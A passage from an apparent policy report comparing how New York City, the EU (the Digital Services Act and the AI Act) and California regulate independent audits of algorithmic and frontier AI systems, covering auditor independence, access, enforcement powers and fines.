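All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the check could find flaws in those audits but could not find employers that had skipped one. Those employers are presumably the worse offenders.

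The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because the department had barely looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, agreeing to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all 17 potential problems.

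Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement. They work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so the firm would benefit if more employers felt they needed an audit.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. Timko and Schmidt, summarizing the review, call such actions "rare" and say the department did not follow them up. Either way, low compliance is poor evidence that the fines are too small, as Groves suggests. Half a million dollars a year is a lot for most employers, but they had little reason to expect any fine.

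### New York in 2026

The department now has a more aggressive leader. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan, has been commissioner for most of 2026. The mayor has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools now. In a speech this autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

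Levine can address the weak enforcement and perhaps the narrow scope. The three-part test is in the department's own rules, so the department could presumably rewrite it without a new law. But the department can't make employers act on a bad result, because the law doesn't require them to.

A December 2025 amendment to New York's Human Rights Law may partly fill that gap. The law now states expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that an employer would then have to show that its tool is job-related and necessary, and that no less discriminatory method would do. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in such a case. That risk gives an employer a reason to fix its tool, but also another reason to decide that it doesn't need an audit.

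Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, drew on New York's but requires employers to tell applicants about the software instead of having it audited, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider an employer's own bias testing when deciding discrimination claims. Illinois also requires notices instead of audits, and since January 2026 it has banned AI in employment decisions where the effect is discriminatory. Both states regulate discriminatory results more directly than New York City does, but it is too early to know whether that works better.

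### Europe's yearly platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, sets rules for how online platforms deal with illegal content and other harms. The largest platforms and search engines have extra duties, including a yearly assessment of the "systemic" risks their services create, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Article 37 requires an independent audit of their compliance every year. The European Commission decides which platforms these extra duties cover, so a social network cannot declare itself exempt the way a New York employer can.

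The platform chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must not have conflicts of interest, such as selling the platform consulting on the matters it audits, and its fee can't depend on the result. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, argue that these safeguards are too weak given the money involved. They point to a late addition to the detailed audit rules that lets a firm audit a platform under the DSA even if it already audits the platform's accounts. They ask whether PwC or EY would hesitate to publish a negative report about Google or Meta when that company is also a valuable accounting client. The platform's compliance officer, whose job includes reducing the risks under review, also organises and supervises the audit.

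The DSA has no ready-made test like the impact ratio, and the platform first proposes the benchmarks for judging its own compliance. An auditor that criticises a benchmark can still give a favourable opinion, "positive with comments". Terzis and colleagues worry that platforms will look for auditors with easy benchmarks. Companies also write the standards under the White House accord, but a DSA auditor can compare the benchmarks with the duties set by law.

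They are most concerned about Article 37(5), which lets an auditor leave out anything it could not audit as long as it explains why. An auditor could do the easy work of checking whether a platform has a working complaints form, then declare the effect of its recommendation system on an election too hard to assess. The report would still look like an audit of the whole platform.

Some exemption of this kind is hard to avoid, since an auditor who can't reach a conclusion should be able to say so. The risk depends on how often auditors use it and for which duties. A regulator can learn both by comparing the reports.

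### What platforms and defenders can answer

The platforms complained that the law asked for too much certainty. Auditors must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence. Google argued that different auditors would apply this standard inconsistently in a field without settled rules. Booking.com argued that other sectors generally use it only for things that can be measured in numbers.

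Terzis and colleagues agree that the standard fits badly, but draw the opposite lesson. They fear auditors will respond by concentrating on whatever is easy to standardise, and would prefer more inventive methods, with the auditor's assumptions stated openly.

Their paper is a forecast based on the legal texts, companies' submissions and the way audit firms advertised themselves, written before the new system had much of a track record. It shows convincingly where a platform and its auditor could weaken an audit, but not how often they have done so.

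The law also has several strengths that the voluntary arrangements at AI companies lack. An auditor is entitled to all the data it needs, explanations of the algorithms, and access to staff and premises, including those of subcontractors. OpenAI, by contrast, approves which employees Apollo Research may talk to. The auditor must name the people who did the work, and the final report must include the audit contract as an annex, so readers can check the agreed scope. Google objected to the contract rule, but it was kept.

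A platform can still ask for confidentiality, and the auditor can remove confidential material from the published version. The rules also set no minimum time for the work. SecureBio's experience of having four days with OpenAI's Astra model suggests this could matter a great deal. Terzis and colleagues recommend that regulators list the information auditors should always receive and require auditors to disclose any requests that a platform refused. METR proposes similar openness about redactions for AI companies.

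A platform whose audit report is not fully positive has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. Even if the audit is favorable, the Commission can do its own investigation and fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA.

Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a regulator can also request a platform's data to study systemic risks. They can contradict the auditor the platform chose without losing a client, but each request covers only a specific project.

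Britain's Online Safety Act gives the regulator, Ofcom, more say in who examines a platform. Ofcom can commission a report from a "skilled person" or approve one the platform proposes. Terzis and colleagues note that the act gives little detail on independence and that Ofcom expects to use the power mainly in serious cases. Still, the act shows that a regulator can choose an outside examiner without replacing the whole audit market.

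### How the two laws answer the six questions

| Question | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays the auditor? | The employer or the vendor | The platform |
| Against what standard? | A fixed calculation with no pass mark | All the platform's duties under the DSA, using benchmarks it proposes |
| With what access? | Left to the auditor to negotiate | A legal right to data, staff and premises, but no minimum time |
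| Who sees the findings? | Everyone, if the employer decides that the law applies | Everyone, apart from confidential material |
| What must follow a bad finding? | Nothing under this law | The platform must act or justify not acting |
| Who can compel it? | The city, which rarely has | The Commission, through investigations and fines |

New York set an audit standard and rules on publication, but the standard is so narrow that a tool can meet it on random data. The EU did better on access and consequences, but it left the hardest part, deciding what counts as adequate protection against a vague risk, largely to the platform and an auditor the platform can replace.

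Auditing frontier AI looks more like auditing online platforms under EU law than auditing hiring tools under New York's, because there is no agreed numerical measure of whether a model is safe. A law that required frontier audits on the EU's terms would give METR or Apollo much stronger rights than they have now. But AI companies would still choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat once did.

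## California's 2026 auditor laws: supervised auditors, optional audits

New York City and the EU require companies to buy audits, but neither licenses the auditors. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate who may audit AI systems but do not require developers to have their systems audited. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules for their work. SB 813 lets the state approve some of them as independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check AI systems against set criteria.

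### The register

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered" AI audit without registering with California's Government Operations Agency (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, any certifications, the California laws it audits under, and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies. Auditors don't have to pass an entrance test, but they must staff each audit with people who together have the necessary skills.

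An audit is covered if it assesses controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether OpenAI follows the safety framework that SB 53, California's disclosure law, requires it to publish would presumably count, but METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research probably would not. A company that wants a looser arrangement could avoid the register by commissioning an "evaluation" instead, much as New York employers can decide that their hiring software is exempt.

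Registered auditors must follow four main independence rules:

- They may not audit a company if they have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count as such a tie.
- They may not evaluate their own work, such as a control they helped design.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or negotiate a job with the audited company until the audit is over.
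- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job with a material part in the subject of the audit.

Under the White House accord, companies hire auditors a month before they need any internal standards, so an auditor could help write the standards it later audits. The second rule would address this weakness by barring such an auditor from conducting a covered audit of those standards once the register is running.

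The 12-month gap is fairly lenient. A researcher who left OpenAI's monitoring team for an audit firm would have to wait a year before auditing that monitoring, but could start on the company's biology safeguards immediately. An earlier version of the bill covered anyone the company had employed in the past year, whatever their job. It also barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months afterwards, a restriction the final law dropped. Loosening the first restriction makes sense in a field with so few qualified people. Dropping the second is harder to defend, because an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to judge it favorably.

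The auditor's report must describe the scope and results of the audit, the supporting evidence and, where appropriate, measures to fix each deficiency. The auditor must also report whether the company has followed its own safety standards, where these are within the audit's scope. It has to list anything within the scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its access, and sign a statement that it followed the law.

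The duty to disclose gaps may be the most useful of these for frontier AI, because neither California law gives auditors a right of access. If a company refused to show its staff's internal messages, the auditor could not force it to, but would have to record the gap in its report if it was material. The report goes to the audited company, but nobody has to publish it, and the state's website will list the auditors without their findings.

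Auditors must keep their reports and supporting evidence for at least ten years, and a company can't make its auditor destroy an embarrassing file during that time. This could matter in court, since an injured person may sue long after the audit.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and audit firms may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer it to the attorney general. AB 1405 itself sets no fines.

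Licensed accountants satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares accounting firms a second set of rules, but the largest audit firms and a nonprofit such as METR would answer to different supervisors. Accountants' supervisors may also not be strict enough. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined just $745,000.

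### The approved organisations

Customers can learn little about an auditor's competence from its registration. SB 813 adds a second, optional tier to address this (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). An IVO is an auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO.

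At a minimum, the agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its ability to assess risk, its handling of conflicts of interest, and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may take payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also consider grounds for removal, including misleading audit reports, poor cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's objectivity. Each year an IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in its funding relevant to its independence.

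These rules leave some difficult cases to the agency. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) raises one in connection with SB 813, the free OpenAI credits that METR and Redwood Research used in the Hugging Face investigation. The criteria will have to settle whether free computing from the company under investigation counts as a conflict of interest. Banning it might leave nonprofits unable to afford the work.

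SB 813 does not specify how safe a model has to be. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies help identify standards. Two IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model by using different tests, and both could keep their designation. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, and it distinguished audits of legal compliance from assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law includes neither feature.

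### Earlier dates, and evaluators inside the laboratories

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought the deadlines forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) and the legal news site Mondaq (2026) give the new dates.

| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and application rules for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
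| Register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The register should therefore be open for 13 months before anyone has to be on it. Signatories to the White House accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, before California will have approved any.

The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to change state law to require frontier companies to have an IVO on site. The IVO would conduct regular audits and evaluations, according to Random Lengths News (2026). The other proposals were for IVOs to verify the safety documents that companies file with the state, and for companies to build an emergency "kill switch" whose effectiveness an IVO would keep checking. Newsom had vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study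 "kill switch" creation* (2026).

None of this requires companies to do anything yet. METR's researchers work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, and the order only raises the question of whether a law should require something similar.

### Who has to be audited

SB 813 explicitly does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 does not require audits either; it imposes duties on auditors, and only if a company hires them.

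A draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits of frontier developers from 2030, but California's legislators removed the requirement in 2025 to reduce opposition.

SB 1119 requires chatbot operators to undergo independent child-safety audits, while SB 813 lets frontier developers avoid scrutiny by not hiring an auditor. A child-safety audit would probably be a covered audit under AB 1405, in which case the operator would have to use a registered auditor from 2029. AB 1405 does not delay audits that other laws require before it takes effect.

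One possible reason for the difference is that legislators can already point to particular children who have been harmed, while a catastrophe caused by a frontier model is still a forecast. But the usual argument against compulsory frontier audits, that there are no settled standards for them, also applies to judging whether a chatbot is safe for a lonely 13-year-old.

Unlike California, Illinois requires independent audits of major frontier developers every year. Its governor signed the requirement into law in July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). For now, though, Illinois does not have rules for auditors like California's.

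### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 encourages audits mainly through one sentence about lawsuits. If someone sues over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit was done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

This is far less than the bill once offered. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by AI certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated.

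Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for failing to take reasonable care. Under the 2025 version, a developer with a valid certificate could have ended the case by producing it. Under the final law, the developer can show the jury its audit as evidence that it was careful. The hospital can respond with, for example, an email showing that a manager ignored a warning, and the jury weighs both.

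The law refers only to whether an audit took place, not to its result, so the hospital could rely on the audit even if the auditor found the flaw that the criminals later used. The protection may not depend on hiring an IVO, because the clause refers to the standard and does not specify who did the audit. It is also unclear what counts as a standard "identified" under a law that never directs the agency to adopt one for model safety.

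A court would probably let a jury hear about a careful audit even without the clause, at least in a negligence case. The clause may add more in lawsuits over defective products, because the maker's care is often irrelevant in those cases and the clause covers any lawsuit alleging that an AI system caused harm. Mondaq calls the clause's exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

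A company that skips the audit faces no automatic penalty, and the law does not make anyone liable solely for failing to meet one of its standards. A plaintiff could still argue that a careful developer would have bought an audit once approved organisations existed, and this argument would get stronger if most competitors had bought one. Mondaq advises companies to decide deliberately whether to get an audit and to document the decision, and advises investors to ask more questions if a company has no audit record.

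### Competing private regulators

SB 813 is a cut-down version of an idea that Gillian Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic set out in 2023 under the name "regulatory markets". In their version, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators but can choose which. The government supervises the regulators and withdraws the licence of any whose clients miss the targets.

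The case for this is that governments are short of people who understand frontier models, and a rule written in a legislature is out of date by the time it takes effect. Private regulators could pay for experts and try different methods. One might monitor a model's internal workings while another tests its safeguards by attacking them. Companies would pick the regulators that reached the same outcome in a cheaper or less intrusive way, so each regulator would have a reason to find one.

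Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, has argued for a similar scheme. Governments would set the standards and IVOs would work to them, which he says would "insulate the facts" from the coercive choices that are part of politics. As Scholl summarises it, joining would be optional, and developers that joined would get partial protection from liability. Scholl adds that Freedman leaves out a feature of the Hadfield and Clark plan, in which a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on its clients. Without penalties, the regulator could act against a bad client only by dropping it and losing the fee.

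Scholl doubts that facts can be insulated from politics, since vaccines are safe and have become a political fight anyway. The more serious objection is that if developers choose their IVO, each IVO will do the minimum that the government's standards require and compete on speed and cost. Scholl again cites the credit rating agencies before 2008 as a precedent. The penalties for bad ratings were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival, while refusing business would have reduced their market share immediately.

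Scholl also expects less help from customers than in other industries. Builders would like weak fire codes, but people who buy buildings want strict ones because their own property could burn. Some AI buyers, by contrast, might prefer a lightly checked model because they see light checking as a sign that the developer concentrates on useful features.

The scheme also depends on the government being able to tell which IVOs are failing, which it can't do from outcomes when disasters are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict IVO leaves its clients with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and a lax one leaves them with a 1 in 100 chance. After five years, the lax one would have a 95% chance of a clean record and the strict one a 99.5% chance. The government would most likely see two clean records and renew both licences. Supervisors would have to judge IVOs by their methods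 instead, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme assumes governments lack.

Two provisions of SB 813 are good replies to Scholl. One bans payments that depend on the audit's result, and the other lets the agency remove an IVO for conduct that casts doubt on its objectivity. These should stop the most blatant abuses, but a developer can still switch to another IVO after a harsh report, which was the problem with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

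A better reply is that the legal protection is weak. If a certificate brought immunity, a developer would look for whoever issued certificates most easily. Under the final law, a jury decides how much weight to give an audit, and the hospital's lawyers will point out that this one took four days and skipped the relevant risk. A lenient audit therefore gives a developer little protection. The drawback is that a thorough audit gives only somewhat more, so a developer has less reason to volunteer for one.

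Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient IVO. Scholl notes that it was part of the solution discussed for the rating agencies, but objects that it would destroy the competition meant to improve the science of testing. IVOs could still compete, though for work from the state instead of for clients, if the state assigned audits itself and gave more of them to IVOs whose findings hold up in repeat tests. Nobody has tried this for AI.

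### The industry's objections and the laboratories' support

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, opposed AB 1405. Its concerns included the cost of audits and the immaturity of the auditing industry, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). At a hearing, according to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a register without them would breed distrust. A witness from the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that business would not work without audited financial statements.

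The Chamber had a point, since a customer could easily mistake a registration number for a mark of quality. The legislature made some concessions. It moved the register's start from January 2027 in the first drafts to 2029 in the final law (before Newsom's order brought it forward again), and it required the state to say on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

Software companies also object to fragmented rules. A developer might need one audit for Illinois and another for the EU, each by different criteria, and pay twice for a review of the same documents. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable and to accept earlier audits that satisfy substantially similar requirements. According to Mondaq, acceptance isn't automatic, because someone has to compare the old audit with California's requirements and fill any gaps.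 California also can't make Illinois accept audits done to California's criteria. But fragmentation is a weak objection to these two laws, because they don't add a compulsory audit and the extra paperwork falls mainly on auditors.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). They had little to lose, since neither law requires them to do anything. Both had already promised to allow outside assessors, and a state-approved assessor would make the results more credible than one with no credentials. An audit might also help a little in court, where OpenAI is already a defendant. Anthropic naturally had some sympathy for Clark's idea, since he works there.

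Both companies also backed the Illinois act, which requires them to undergo audits, and argued that more capable systems need new standards, so they may not have wanted only a weak law. Compulsory audits may also benefit them, because the fixed cost is small for OpenAI but considerable for a company trying to catch up with it.

### The November recommendations

Newsom's order led to a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four experts. The report's support for licensed verifiers is unsurprising, since Hadfield was one of the four, but its proposals go well beyond SB 813. The state would set baseline standards, and independent testing would be mandatory during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed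 IVOs would turn the standards into tests, get sufficient access to the models, and give regulators unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports.

This would fill most of the gaps in the September laws. For example, regulators would see the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's public assessment, but rival companies would not.

The report also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Even an auditor that takes no fees has reason to want this change. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them.

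The recommendations have no force unless the legislature acts on them, and its members can introduce bills from 7 December. Anthropic has welcomed the report's direction on independent evaluation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", but his pledge does not include compulsory audits.

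## The EU AI Act: binding duties backed by removal from the market

California's laws regulate auditors but don't require AI developers to hire one, whereas the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, regulates the AI products themselves. It sets conditions for selling AI in the EU and lets public authorities act against products that break them. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, describes the Act as essentially a product safety law that treats AI systems much like toys or medical devices. The Act covers any company that sells in the EU, so OpenAI and Anthropic must comply, as European firms do.

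The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as recognising employees' emotions at work, and requires labels on some others, such as deepfakes. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems and on the largest general-purpose models. High-risk systems are AI products for settings where a mistake could seriously harm someone, such as hiring or medicine, and they must pass a check before sale. General-purpose models can perform many tasks, and the largest include the frontier models. Companies can release general-purpose models without approval, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can act against them afterwards.

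### High-risk systems: the check before sale

The maker of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, let people oversee the system, and make it accurate and secure. A *conformity assessment* checks whether the maker has done all this. After the assessment and before selling the system, the maker must sign a declaration, put the CE mark on the product (the mark found on European toys and electrical goods) and, for most stand-alone systems, register it in an EU database.

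In most cases the maker assesses its own system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as face recognition, whose maker fully applied official standards | The maker or an outside body, as the maker prefers |
| Biometric system whose maker did not, or for which no standards exist | An outside body |
| System for hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or courts | The maker |
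| AI safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device or toy | Whoever the law on that product requires |

The outside assessors are *notified bodies*, usually private testing firms approved by a national authority. Including AI in a regulated product does not by itself mean that a notified body must assess it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that a manufacturer may keep assessing its own product if the law covering that product allows it and the manufacturer has also followed official standards for the AI requirements.

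New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of software that ranks job applicants, while in the EU the software's maker will assess it without an outside auditor. But the EU's duties cover much more than the single ratio in New York's audit, and companies will find it harder to exempt themselves quietly than New York employers do. A company that thinks its system is not really high-risk must write down why and register the system before selling it. An authority can ask for the reasoning, overrule it, and fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

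Where the law requires a notified body, the maker can generally choose which one and pays its fee, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The Act has some protection against shopping around. Notified bodies must tell one another about approvals they have refused or withdrawn, and their certificates last at most four or five years. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

The July amendments go further for a very small number of systems. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, or runs one inside a very large online platform, the Commission takes charge of the assessment and assigns it to a notified body. The company still pays, but the notified body acts for the Commission and can lose the job immediately for poor work. This is similar to the use of assigned auditors in the Gujarat trial.

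The EU has postponed all of these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody knows yet how well the checks will work.

### What the largest models must do

All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose reach or abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also classify models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

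For these models the developer must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

None of these duties requires an outside evaluator, so a developer could do all the testing itself under the Act. The request for outside evaluators comes from a voluntary code.

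### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in a process that the AI Office organised, and the Commission published it in July 2025. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must show compliance some other way.

The code's safety and security chapter asks a signatory to set out in advance what level of risk it will accept, and to report to the AI Office on each new model around the time of release. The company must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

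1. The company can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has already gone through a full assessment.
2. The company looked early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

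The first exception is sensible for small updates, although the developer makes the comparison itself. The second could matter a great deal, because few organisations can do this work and the White House accord is increasing demand for them. A company that offers poor terms may also struggle to find a willing evaluator. The company chooses and pays the evaluators, and the code gives it considerable say over their access.

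*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign at all, so the AI Office has to judge whatever alternative evidence Meta offers.

The July amendments slightly weakened the code's legal status by removing the Commission's option to formally approve it and give it general validity across the EU. According to the amendments, signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies, though official standards will once they exist.

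### From a question to a withdrawal

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models build up in steps, though it does not always have to take every one:

1. *Dialogue.* The AI Office can start with a structured discussion of the company's tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
2. *Request for information.* The Commission can ask for the model's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance, and it sets a deadline.
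3. *Evaluation.* If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself. It can ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts.
4. *Measures.* The Commission can ask the company to correct a breach. It can also ask for safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.
5. *Restriction or withdrawal.* The Commission can ask the company to limit sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.
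6. *Fine.* The Commission can fine a company that broke the rules, misled it, refused access or ignored a requested measure, if the company acted intentionally or negligently.

When the Commission evaluates a model, it chooses the outside experts, and the company can neither dismiss them nor legally refuse them access. METR and Apollo Research have no such protection at Anthropic and OpenAI. But these evaluations are special investigations, and the law doesn't require one for each model.

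The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion for 2025, so its maximum would be about $6 billion:

$$0.03 \times \$201\text{ billion} \approx \$6.0\text{ billion}$$

Anthropic's leaked filing shows 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, which would make its maximum fine $138 million. Its revenue and operating loss imply that it spent about $12.6 billion that year, so that fine would equal about four days of spending. The cap is based on the previous year's sales, so it also lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company.

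Being shut out of the EU would usually cost a developer more than a fine, since one that makes more than 3% of its sales there would lose more revenue in a year than it would pay in one maximum fine. But the Act's article on models lets the Commission "request" a withdrawal, and the stated penalty for ignoring the request is a fine, so a company might decide that it is cheaper to pay. The Commission could presumably fine it again, and few companies would want an open fight with the regulator of such a large market, but nobody has tested this.

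The Commission has stronger tools against the products built on these models. Since July the AI Office has supervised AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It can order such a system off the market and inspect a company's premises in the EU, where its officials may copy records, seal rooms and question staff. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For Anthropic, that would be about $630,000 a day, based on its 2025 revenue.

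The right to enter premises applies only in the EU, so it does not cover the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI or Anthropic. The duties that now apply to a chatbot are mostly the Act's bans and labelling rules, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### What applies in December 2026

| Duty | Status |
|---|---|
| Original bans, such as emotion recognition at work | In force since February 2025 |
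| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties, for models already on sale before August 2025 | Compliance due by 2 August 2027 |
| Chatbots must identify themselves; deepfakes need labels | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
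| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The new ban applies to a general image generator only if such output is foreseeable and the maker lacks adequate safeguards against it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation into X in January over sexual images made with its Grok tool. The Commission had to use the Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, because the AI Act had no such ban at the time.

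The AI Office used its new powers over models within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks.

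The question about outside evaluations matters most for audits because it means a public authority is checking how companies have met a promise in a voluntary code, and a false or incomplete answer could bring a fine. No US agency has that task under the White House accord. But enforcement is at an early stage. Mätzler was still writing about the first requests on 2 December, and the Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model under the Act.

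The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has opened a whistleblower tool and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee who thinks a manager suppressed a safety warning could use the whistleblower tool without telling OpenAI or its assessors.

### Late launches

The most common complaint about European rules is that products arrive late or not at all. The launch dates of several well-known AI products support it:

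| Product | United States | EU | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Questions from the Irish data protection authority |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Dispute over training on users' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | Competition rules, according to Apple |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | End of February 2025 | OpenAI named no specific law |

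Meta also withheld some models from the EU. Its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can process images, released in September 2024, excluded companies and individuals based there. Meta had blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment.

These delays were real, and a European firm that wanted to build on Llama's image models lost more than a few months. But they are weak evidence against the AI Act in particular, because all of them began before its duties on models applied, and when companies named a cause, they usually cited data protection or competition law. Some of the delay also served a purpose, as when Google gave users more information and more control over their data before launching Bard in the EU.

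A better test would compare launches since August 2025, when the duties on models began, and separate the Act's effect from that of older laws. Most of the largest Western developers have signed the code, which suggests they think the European market is worth the effort of complying. A company could still leave the most capable version of a product out of Europe without announcing it, which would be hard to measure.

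### Small firms, missing standards and a small regulator

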